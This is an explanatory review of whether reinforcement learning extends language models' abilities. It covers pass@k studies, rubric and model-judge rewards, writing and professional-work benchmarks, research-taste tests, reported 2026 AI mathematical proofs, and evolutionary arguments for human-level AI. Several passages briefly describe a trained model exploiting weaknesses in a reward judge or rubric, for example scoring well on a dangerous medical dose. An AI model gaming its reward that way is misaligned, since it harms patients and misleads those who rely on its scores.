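Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Its pass@1 is 2%, and its pass@256 is $1-0.98^{256}$, or about 99%. If training raises the success rate on one problem to 90% and lowers the other to zero, pass@1 rises to 45%, but pass@256 falls to 50% because no number of attempts will solve the second problem. The base model overtakes the trained one at 35 attempts. The trained model is therefore better for someone who needs an answer immediately, while the base model is better for someone with a proof checker and time for 256 attempts.

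### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by RLVR on six mathematics benchmarks. The trained models did much better on the first attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On the Minerva benchmark, the largest base model led by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts. Programming problems and mathematics problems with pictures gave similar results.

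The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter model themselves on 2,000 olympiad-style problems, and tested it on 821 new ones as training went on.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
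| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the benefit on new problems came in the first 150 steps. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by 3 points but lowered pass@256 by more than 4. By the end, with 256 attempts at each of the 821 new problems, the model could solve about 43 fewer than before training.

One base model solved 23 of the 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, at least once over repeated attempts. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19, all of them among the 23. Part of the decline occurs because trained models tend to give similar answers each time. But when Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as the base model's, it still solved fewer problems than the base model.

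They concluded that the base model sets the limit on what current RLVR can achieve, though some of their results fit this less well. On the easier MATH500 benchmark, models trained with each of the six algorithms they tried scored slightly higher than the base model at 256 attempts. In one set of programming problems, the trained model failed to solve four that the base model could solve, but solved one that the base model could not.

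Training a small model on long worked solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, raised its pass@k well above its base model's at every $k$ tested. So the small model had room for abilities that reinforcement learning on its own attempts hadn't produced.

### Which problems a model gains and loses

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, compared models question by question, because an average can hide gains that losses cancel out. They also point out that a language model's chance of producing a correct answer never starts at exactly zero, because the model gives some tiny probability to every text it is allowed to write. In practice, it matters whether a correct answer turns up in a feasible number of attempts. If 8,192 attempts all fail, for example, we can be 95% confident that the success rate is below about 1 in 2,700.

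They mainly studied ProRL, a method for prolonged reinforcement learning. Its developers had argued that earlier experiments stopped too soon and covered only one field, usually mathematics. ProRL trains a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, with changes meant to keep it exploring. One change is to periodically reset the reference model from which the KL penalty measures drift.

ProRL made the model far more reliable on some tasks. On a hard graph-colouring task, the trained model solved 96% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the base model, although both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a leg-counting task, the trained model solved 28% on the first attempt and the base model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts the base model solved 40% and the trained model only 30%.

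Across all 3,404 questions, the second version of the ProRL model solved 48 that its base model never solved, and failed to solve 175 that the base model had solved. Luck alone can't explain why there were 3.6 losses for every gain, because it should produce about as many of each. It could still account for some of the changes, since a very rare success may turn up for one model and not the other. Losses also outnumbered gains in the other seven comparisons, though sometimes only narrowly (23 to 16 for one 14-billion-parameter model).

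Some of the gains look real. On three puzzle tasks, an early ProRL model stayed ahead of its base model through the largest number of attempts the researchers tried. Of the 48 newly solved questions, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits the ProRL developers' view that RLVR adds most where the base model had little relevant training.

Wu and colleagues also trained one base model on the same collection of problems twice, once by imitating worked solutions and once by reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts per question, the imitation-trained model solved at least as many questions as the base model on all six benchmarks, while the reinforcement-trained model solved fewer on four. On Minerva, the reinforcement-trained model solved 41% of questions on the first attempt, compared with 36% for the imitation-trained model, but only 55% within 256 attempts, compared with 67%.

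### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Pass@k counts a lucky guess as a success. Answers in the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, attribute much of the base models' apparent strength to lucky guesses. Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning behind it (the "chain of thought") are correct.

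One study compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). On ordinary pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts reaches the right answer, the base model caught up as k increased. When the reasoning also had to be correct, as judged by another language model, the trained model scored higher at every k up to 1,024.

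They also prove that training on final answers alone can favour correct reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that correct reasoning leads to the right answer, and $\beta$ the chance that faulty reasoning does. Suppose $\alpha=0.9$, $\beta=0.3$, and the model reasons correctly in 20% of its attempts. Its average score is then $0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.3=0.42$. GRPO subtracts this average from each score, so correct reasoning averages 0.48 and faulty reasoning −0.12. Training therefore makes correct reasoning more common, even though the score depends only on the final answer.

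The proof requires $\alpha$ to be larger than $\beta$, and some attempts to succeed while others fail. It therefore applies only to problems that the model already solves some of the time. It doesn't show that training can enable the model to solve problems it never solved before, so it is compatible with Yue and colleagues' view.

The experimental results are harder to reconcile. Yue and colleagues had also worried about guessing, so they themselves read the reasoning for the hardest questions that their models solved. On an easy benchmark, the base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions. On the AIME, the base model had done so for 5 of 6 and the trained model for 4 of 6. Six questions are too few to rule out widespread guessing. Wen and colleagues covered far more questions, but used a fairly small model as the judge.

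Programming is a better test because a program is very unlikely to pass a set of tests by luck. Yue and colleagues still found the base models catching up in programming. However, Wen and colleagues cite another team whose trained model kept its lead on recent programming problems. Guessing therefore explains some of the conflict in mathematics, but it can't explain why results also differ in programming.

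### Training length and combined skills

Longer training doesn't explain the conflict by itself either. In the table above, longer training narrowed what the model could solve, but ProRL trained for even longer, on a wider range of tasks, and produced some new successes along with many losses. Wu and colleagues also found that gains can be temporary. On two mathematics benchmarks, the model solved more questions partway through training than at the start, but fewer by the end. The range of training tasks and how well pretraining had covered them probably matter more than the number of steps, though no experiment here varied these factors one at a time.

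Greater reliability alone can produce what looks like a new ability. If a model gets each step of a five-step task right 10% of the time, it completes the whole task once in 100,000 attempts, and even 1,024 attempts have only about a 1% chance of including a success. If training raises the success rate on each step to 90%, the model completes the task 59% of the time, even though it could already do each step some of the time before training.

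The model couldn't learn this by practising the full task, because almost every attempt would score zero. It would have to practise the steps separately or start with easier tasks that use some of them. Engineers call such a planned sequence a curriculum, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with one can take a model beyond what its base model can do. The usual pass@k experiments would miss much of this effect if their benchmarks contained few problems that combine skills in ways the base model almost never manages.

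Evidence from the small open models of 2025 favours the view that RLVR mostly makes existing successes more reliable, with a few real gains and a larger number of losses. This may not hold for reinforcement learning in general. The models had between 1 and 32 billion parameters, most of the training was short by the standards of large companies, and nobody has published a comparable experiment on a leading model of 2026.

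### How much a pass-or-fail score can teach

Toby Ord gives a reason to expect slow progress from RLVR on long tasks, whatever the algorithm, in Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). He compares how much information each kind of training offers for the same amount of computation. If a model succeeds with probability $p$, a result of pass or fail carries on average

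$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. This reaches its maximum of one bit at $p=0.5$. At $p=0.01$ it is only 0.08 bits, because a failure was almost certain anyway.

If an attempt takes 100,000 tokens and ends with a single pass or fail, the model gets at most 0.00001 bits of information per token. In pretraining, every token tests a prediction. Ord estimates that each token provides at most 16 bits early on and about 3 bits for most of training, once the model predicts text well. At 3 bits, pretraining provides 300,000 times as much information per token. For attempts of a million tokens, which Ord thought plausible for the hardest tasks of 2025, the ratio is 3 million.

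Ord notes that these are limits on how much a model could learn, and that it may learn less in either case. He adds that knowing whether a piece of work succeeded is worth more than knowing the exact wording of a careless internet comment. Engineers can sometimes give partial credit, which carries more than one bit, though Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it.

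This argument fits the pass@k results rather well. Picking one solution out of $N$ equally likely ones takes $\log_2 N$ bits. If a base model writes a correct solution once in a thousand attempts, about 10 bits are enough to single it out. A little information can therefore make the model much more reliable. Teaching it something it would almost never write takes far more information.

But Ord's argument implies a limit on how fast a model learns, not on how good it can become. A game of Go also ends in a win or a loss, and programs that learned from those results alone became better than any person. They could play an enormous number of games because each one took little compute. By contrast, a million attempts of 100,000 tokens each would require a language model to generate 100 billion tokens, and would provide at most a million bits of information, which pretraining could provide in about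 330,000 tokens.

Ord guesses that reinforcement learning will produce great depth in the areas companies train on, but less of the unplanned breadth that came with pretraining. His main precedent is DeepMind's early game-playing programs, for which training on one Atari game usually made it harder to learn another. The comparison may be too pessimistic, because language models begin with much broader knowledge. McGrew's remark that mathematical training helps with legal reasoning also counts against Ord's guess. Measuring how far skills spread to subjects outside the training set would test the guess better than results in mathematics, which companies train on heavily.

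### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

In 2026, leading systems produced mathematical results that no person had achieved. The first of the two most famous results concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute made this one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. On 8 September, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presented a proof that a smooth flow can break down in this way.

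OpenAI ran about 10,000 copies of an unreleased model at once. The copies exchanged messages, ran code and read from a stored copy of the internet, and they reached a proof after about 88 hours and 130 billion tokens of output. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean and verify it. OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck estimated that the computation cost several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

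OpenAI's staff guided the work a good deal. They chose the problems and assigned different versions of each to separate groups of agents. When some agents solved a related problem about frictionless fluids, staff moved others from the remaining Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. They also used another AI tool to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on.

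The basic strategy came from two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. They had shown how to combine infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that breaks down, but the outside force needed to drive it was too irregular to meet the prize's conditions. The agents found a way to make the force smooth. Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official description of the problem, called Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa the heroes of the story.

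The Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the proof, but the check was OpenAI's own. In November, Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* reported that mathematicians thought the proof looked correct but hadn't fully vetted it. According to Howlett's *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, most specialists were trying to find a breakdown without any outside force. The official wording allows a force, so the proof answers the prize question but not the one most specialists cared about. Three mathematicians have since shown that OpenAI's method can't work without a force.

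In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by the same unreleased model, many with Lean proofs, and warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Engadget's *Anthropic employee claims to have proven the most famous math problem* cautioned in November that confirming them could take some time. Until mathematicians have checked them, the number of manuscripts is a poor measure of how much the model achieved.

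### The Riemann hypothesis proof

The Riemann hypothesis, another of the Millennium problems, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had made with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and there is no version that a person could read.

Outsiders checked the proof within a day. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two independent tools confirmed that its final theorem is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as already stated in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library, which guards against a proof of some easier statement. Several separately written proof checkers also accepted it. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Andrew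 Sutherland of MIT independently found that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. The Clay Institute still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November because its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance.

It is less clear who contributed what. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from a method that Sergei Stepanov used in 1969 to prove a similar statement in a simpler setting. Stepanov's proof depends on a technique from calculus that doesn't work for whole numbers, and the new proof replaces it with a long chain of transformations. Press accounts differ on whether Alpöge or Claude came up with the chain. Alpöge credits Claude with crucial steps and admits he isn't yet an expert in the parts it worked out. Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the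 hypothesis, told AFP he didn't think any human was about to find this proof.

### What the proofs add to the dispute

Nobody had written either proof before, so the systems can't have copied them. This is strong evidence against the idea that language models can only reproduce reasoning people have already written down. It is weaker evidence about whether reinforcement learning created the ability, because a base model can also write things nobody has written before. The pass@k dispute is about how often a base model would do this.

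Neither company has provided the information needed to work that out. OpenAI says it has been training its model since 28 August but hasn't said what kind of training it used. Alpöge's announcement didn't name the version of Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. Better pretraining, reinforcement learning, tools, human guidance and the amount of computation could all have contributed. OpenAI's agents also shared their findings, so their work doesn't amount to 10,000 independent attempts of the kind pass@k assumes.

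One reading of the 2025 experiments is that reinforcement learning only makes each step reliable. The proofs make this reading less discouraging, because the reliability of each step could determine whether a system completes a proof this long.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a company would have to give the base model behind one of these systems the same tools, guidance and number of tokens. The base model would need some training on examples to use the tools at all, so a perfectly controlled comparison would be difficult. Lean could then check both models' proofs on the same unsolved problems. If the base model solved about as many, reinforcement learning would have added little beyond speed. If it solved almost none even with a hundred times the tokens, the claim that the base model sets the limit would have little practical use.

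## Whether quality can be optimised when no program can check it

Mathematicians could trust the Riemann proof without reading it because a program had checked every line. No program can do the same for a short story, a kitchen design or a doctor's advice. To train a model on such work, engineers usually use another model to score it, based on written criteria or examples of what experts preferred.

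### From a question to a reward

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medicine and science using a separate marking scheme, or rubric, for each question. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer multiplies his base deficit (a measure of the excess acid) by his weight and by 0.3, which gives 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but it recommends only about 150 mEq at first because correcting the acidity too fast could harm him.

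A language model turned this answer into seven criteria and labelled each by importance. In training, each label had a fixed weight.

| Criterion | Label | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Applies the formula correctly | Essential | 1.0 |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 1.0 |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 0.7 |
| Shows the steps to 780 mEq, then adjusts the dose | Important | 0.7 |
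| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | Important | 0.7 |
| Explains what the base deficit indicates | Optional | 0.3 |
| Doesn't give the full dose without mentioning the risks | Pitfall | 0.9 |

Another model, GPT-4o-mini, acts as judge and decides whether an answer meets each criterion. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer earns:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

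Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The weights add up to 5.3, so an answer that meets every criterion except the optional one gets 5.0/5.3, or 0.94. The model being trained writes 16 answers to each question, and GRPO makes those that score above their average more likely.

Adding up points can rank a dangerous answer above a safe one, because points for correct arithmetic can make up for those lost to bad advice. Suppose we score two worse answers. One says only to give 150 mEq over four hours, and gets 0.36 for recommending the right dose and avoiding the pitfall. The other works through the formula with the patient's data and then recommends all 780 mEq. It gets 0.32, or 0.45 if a generous judge gives credit for the steps.

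Gunjal and colleagues also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single mark from 1 to 10, which worked better overall. A judge marking this way can treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying, but it may not.

Rubrics also repeat mistakes from the questions. A chemistry question in the same collection asks about "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers". The rubric uses the same word and gives credit for explaining what immulcifiers do, so a model could lose marks for pointing out the error.

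### How much the rubric contributes

On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with marking criteria written by doctors, the best rubric-trained model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on a judge model's 1–10 ratings. But GPT-4o-mini supplied both the training rewards and the test scores, and no doctors compared the trained models' answers, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4o-mini's biases rather than better answers. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test where a judge's biases hardly affect the score, the gain was 7%.

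A smaller experiment shows how much the results depend on the reference answer. The researchers trained models on about 3,500 HealthBench conversations and tested them on 1,000 others.

| How the judge scored answers in training | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| One overall mark | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| A rubric written by a model | 32.0% | 35.9% |

Either a rubric or a reference answer alone raised the score by about 8 points, and together they raised it by 12. Rubrics written by people did about as well as the best model-written ones, at 34.8%. Much of the judge's apparent skill thus came from someone having already worked out a good answer. That works for medicine, where many good answers exist, but helps much less with a question nobody has answered.

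The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that combining rubrics for open questions with program-checked rewards works better than using either alone. It also describes rubrics that penalise spurious steps in mathematical solutions, which a program that checks only the final answer would miss. So rubrics can improve training even where a program can check the result.

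Judges can also reason before they score. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents one for factual questions answered from documents. In the paper's example, a model is asked when *1984* was written, finds a document saying the novel was published in 1949, and answers 1949. This matches the document but is wrong, because Orwell wrote the book in 1948. The judge checks whether each sentence of an answer matches the documents, reasons about whether it is also true, and then scores it. It learned this from labels and short explanations written by human annotators.

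The reasoning judge picked out the worst of several answers to a question 36.9% of the time, compared with 32.2% for a judge that gave each answer a single score. The researchers report that training a model with their judge improved correctness by up to 30.3%. However, the judge still missed the worst answer almost two times in three, which leaves many errors for a model to exploit, as happened in the overoptimisation experiments. The judge was also hard to train. Almost 87% of the answers in the data were correct, and reinforcement learning on correctness alone made it worse at finding errors. It improved only when the researchers added a reward for catching them.

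### Fiction judged by readers

The clearest gain in human evaluations comes from a study that used no judge in training. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes to imitate 50 well-known authors in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro got the same instructions, including 20 sample passages from each author. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI excerpts without knowing which was which. Writers never evaluated their own excerpts.

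The trained writers strongly preferred the human excerpts, with an odds ratio of 0.13 for writing quality (1 would mean no preference, and lower values favour the human writers). The researchers then trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into excerpts, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each copy to reproduce the excerpts from the descriptions. The trained writers now chose the AI excerpt in an estimated 58% of comparisons for quality and 74% for closeness to the author's style. For general readers, the estimates were 70% and 80%.

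This training imitated text, as pretraining does, and its objective didn't measure quality, so the quality came from the choice of books. Part of the improvement came from removing bad habits, since the density of clichés explained some of the experts' dislike of the models' writing before this training but almost none of their preferences afterwards. The median cost was $81 per author, and having more of an author's text to train on didn't noticeably improve the imitations.

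The contest favoured the trained models, which had learned from an author's complete works, while the writers had 20 passages and a description of the style. Each of the 30 models also contributed only one excerpt. Readers can judge style from 450 words, but not whether a model can construct a plot or write well without resembling an existing author. The experiment still shows that training can improve prose by the standard of expert readers, at least over a page or so.

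The study also shows that the results of training depend heavily on whose ratings engineers collect. General readers already preferred the AI's writing before the extra training, with an odds ratio of 1.82 for quality, so a reward model trained on their choices would not have penalised the prose that experts disliked. Their ratings would also be a very noisy signal, because they agreed with one another barely more often than chance.

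### Professional work

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark made by OpenAI, tests models on the kind of work people do in offices. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, other experts compared each model's work with the human original without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average. The experts rated 47.6% of the work by the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as at least as good as the human version.

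The same month, October 2025, the best AI agent on another test of professional work succeeded on only 2.5% of projects. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation and data analysis. Evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's version as at least as good as the purchased one.

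GDPval tasks take an expert about seven hours on average, and the prompt supplies all the context. The freelance projects took almost 29 hours on average and require far more visual and audio work. The projects' evaluators agreed with one another more than 94% of the time, but two people who each accepted 2.5% of projects at random would agree 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly all of them. The high agreement is therefore little evidence that the evaluators would agree about good work.

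Several newer generations have replaced the models behind both scores, so the scores are weak evidence of what systems can do in late 2026. They are still useful for comparing kinds of work. OpenAI's models improved roughly linearly on GDPval from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which suggests that each model produced better office documents than the last. The benchmark can't show whether reinforcement learning, better data or larger models caused the improvement.

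Mazeika and colleagues tried grading with rubrics but abandoned them because a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional. They asked evaluators to judge the project as a whole instead. Training on those rubrics would have rewarded the unprofessional designs too.

### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tests whether models can choose good experiments in AI research. The model proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a fixed coding agent does the programming. Each of the eight tasks has a hidden final score and allows 40 hours on one graphics processor. The researchers recruited 24 experts and compared each model with the best expert on each task. If the expert needs 20 processor-hours to reach a score that the model reaches in 10, the model's "compute multiplier" is 2.

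Claude Opus 5.5 reached a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, at about a thirtieth of the experts' cost. Since December 2025, the multiplier of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has grown far more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no sign of speeding up. So the models have improved more in how soon they reach a good result than in how good their final result is.

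But a program can score this kind of judgement, and the model can find out after every experiment whether its choice worked, as Karpathy's conditions require. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore changed four tasks so that the model no longer knew how its work would be scored and got no scores along the way. The multiplier of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, the drops weren't statistically significant. The experts had worked with the score available and might also have slowed down without it.

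The researchers classified 540 model submissions and found no invented components, meaning components that don't exist in the literature. They also found none in about 1,600 other experiments from the best runs. The human submissions contained none either, so this isn't evidence of a limit specific to the models. Tasks that fit into 40 hours on one processor may not require invention. A clearer difference was that the best experts measured how much results vary by chance and ignored improvements smaller than that, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was real.

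### Research without a score

Real research usually has no hidden score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to a leading conference but not yet published. The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results as if for the conference.

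The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug that the researchers had to fix. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' early ideas resembled the authors' own, but the agents misjudged when an idea had failed. They tested promising hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, got poor results, and settled for weaker claims. One planned 42 hours of exploration but chose its approach after five. The other tried a few signals without success and concluded that no usable signal existed, which one of the original authors called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their model-usage budget unused.

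Opus 4.8 had achieved a compute multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, close to the best human experts. It could therefore choose experiments almost as efficiently as an expert when each one produced a score, but it failed when it had to decide for itself what would count as an answer. This comparison isn't controlled, because the software and the research questions differed. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and there were only two. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions failed in a similar way. Neither test included the strongest models of autumn 2026.

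### Is judging easier than producing?

Most attempts to train models on unscored work assume that judging work is easier than producing it. If so, a model could improve by learning from its own judgements. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) tries to exploit this difference in difficulty in fields where no program can check the output.

Checking a formal proof is far easier than finding one, since anyone can run a proof checker. Checking is also easier than producing when flaws are obvious to anyone who looks. More than half of the PDF files that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues told the model to turn its files into images and inspect them, and the squares disappeared. The share of its slide files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and human experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. They changed the model's instructions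 and did not train it, but the same inspection could supply a reward for training.

Models can write research proposals, but judging them well seems to be harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) compared models' choices between pairs of AI safety research proposals with those of experienced researchers. The researchers first discussed their disagreements, and the benchmark kept only the 92 pairs on which they felt confident. People agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time, and Claude Fable 5 did so 60% of the time. With 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score runs from about 50% to 70%, so it may have done little better than chance.

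The AI reviews in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues are harder to interpret. The agents' own reviewer rejected every draft, often for the same reasons as the human experts. Kirgis and colleagues take this as a sign that models are better at judging work than producing it, and that such reviews could drive training. They also admit that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. An outside AI reviewer recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. When a review found a basic flaw, the agents mostly added caveats instead of starting again. A correct review doesn't help a model that can't produce anything better, and reinforcement learning would have the same difficulty if all the attempts were bad.

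A judge that is good enough at the start of training may not remain so. At first it only has to tell a poor essay from a decent one. Later the model's attempts are all decent, and the judge has to rank essays that differ in subtler ways. GDPval's automated grader agreed with human experts 66% of the time, slightly less than the 71% rate at which experts agreed with one another. That is accurate enough to give a useful signal at first, but it doesn't show that the grader would stay accurate on work from a model trained to score well with it.

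Training might still help if judgement learned in one field carried over to others. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a commenter defending the benchmark doubted that gains on one hard-to-verify research test would easily transfer to the next, arguing that models would already be much stronger if they did.

### Which kinds of quality have improved

The best evidence is for prose style. Expert readers preferred human writers' work to a model's before the model was trained, and preferred the model's afterwards. The training needed a body of excellent work to imitate, which limits how far the result extends. Imitation could bring a model close to an admired author, but it does not train the model to prefer a better book that nobody has written.

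Answers to medical questions have improved according to a model judge, and the gains from rubrics look real but modest after accounting for the reference answers. Doctors would have to compare the answers before anyone could say how much patients would benefit. Office documents have improved according to human experts, though any part of training could have caused the improvement.

Models have also become much better at choosing experiments when a program scores the results. The 2026 tests show them well below experienced researchers at deciding which questions are worth asking or when an idea deserves another week, and no experiment here has shown training closing that gap. The view that training reaches high quality only where results can be scored therefore fits research judgement fairly well, but it is too strict for style and presentation.

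## Whether evolution's success shows that human-level intelligence can be built

Experienced researchers can often tell which questions are worth asking, although nobody trained them against a program that scores questions. They learned to do this with brains that evolution produced by selecting for surviving descendants. Some philosophers and technologists infer that engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to build an equally capable machine.

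### The argument in premises

The roboticist Hans Moravec made this argument in 1976. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) quotes him as saying that nature's examples of intelligence "should give us great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He compared this with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible before people managed it.

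The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, puts the argument into premises:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce human-level AI before long.
3. So there will be human-level AI before long, unless a disaster or a decision not to build it gets in the way.

Chalmers uses "human level" to mean at least as intelligent as an average person, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He supports the second premise by pointing out that evolution works without intelligence or foresight, so people should be able to get the same result much faster. He also suggests adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. Anyone who thinks evolution needed supernatural help or enormous luck would then reject the first premise instead of the second.

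People cite evolution's success to support three different conclusions: that a human-level machine is possible at all, that people can build one, and that they will do so soon. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

### Whether it is possible at all

A human brain is a physical object with human-level intelligence, so such objects are possible, even if the brain arose by a fluke. Showing that a machine can also have human-level intelligence takes a separate argument, and Chalmers gives one based on emulation, which means simulating a brain closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain consists of parts that obey physical laws, and that people keep getting better at simulating such systems.

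The physicist Roger Penrose thinks human thought depends on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that, if so, engineers could build devices that use the same processes. The philosopher John Searle objects that an emulation might behave like a person without having a mind. He may be right, but a machine that behaved like a person could still do every cognitive task a person can. Such a machine would be impossible only if human behaviour depended on something that nobody could ever reproduce, perhaps because it isn't physical. Chalmers thinks there is little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

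This case rests on what brains are, so the fact that they evolved adds almost nothing to it. Evolution might be evidence of how hard human-level intelligence is to design, but Shulman and Bostrom question the inference that such designs can't be very hard to find if a process without foresight found one.

### Why our own existence may tell us little

Shulman and Bostrom object that we were bound to find that intelligence had evolved on our planet. Any species able to ask whether intelligence evolved lives on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens elsewhere. They contrast two possibilities. In one, small improvements lead smoothly from simple nervous systems to human brains, and most planets with life end up with intelligence. In the other, evolution needs so much luck that only one in $10^{1000}$ planets with life does. In both cases, the inhabitants of a planet with intelligent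 life would find that intelligence had evolved there.

This also weakens evolution as an answer to worries about training objectives. Selection for descendants produced mathematicians on Earth, but on nearly every other planet with life it may produce nothing more intelligent than an insect.

Suppose the universe contains a trillion planets with life, and we think it equally likely that intelligence evolves on one in ten of them or on one in ten billion. There would then be either 100 billion civilisations or 100. What we can infer from our own existence about which rate is correct depends on how we reason about being observers, and philosophers disagree about that.

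Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as if somebody had picked you at random from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. If that class is all evolved intelligent beings, every member comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true. Finding that intelligence evolved on Earth is therefore not evidence for either hypothesis.

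Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), your existence also favours hypotheses with many observers, other things being equal. You multiply the probability of each hypothesis by the number of observers it implies in situations you couldn't distinguish from your own. If that number is proportional to the number of civilisations, the hypothesis with 100 billion civilisations becomes a billion times more likely than the one with 100.

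| | One planet in ten | One planet in ten billion |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisations in the universe | 100 billion | 100 |
| Share that find intelligence evolved on their planet | 100% | 100% |
| Probability before considering our existence | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
| Probability under SIA | 99.9999999% | 0.0000001% |

Under SIA, we should draw the same conclusion as if somebody had picked one of the trillion planets at random and found intelligent life on it. A supporter of SSA would say that we didn't pick Earth at random, because we could only have found ourselves on a planet with intelligent life.

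The SSA result also depends on the universe being large. If only a billion planets had life, the pessimistic hypothesis would give about a 10% chance that any civilisation existed. Our existence would then favour the optimistic hypothesis by about ten to one, even under SSA.

### Choosing between the two assumptions

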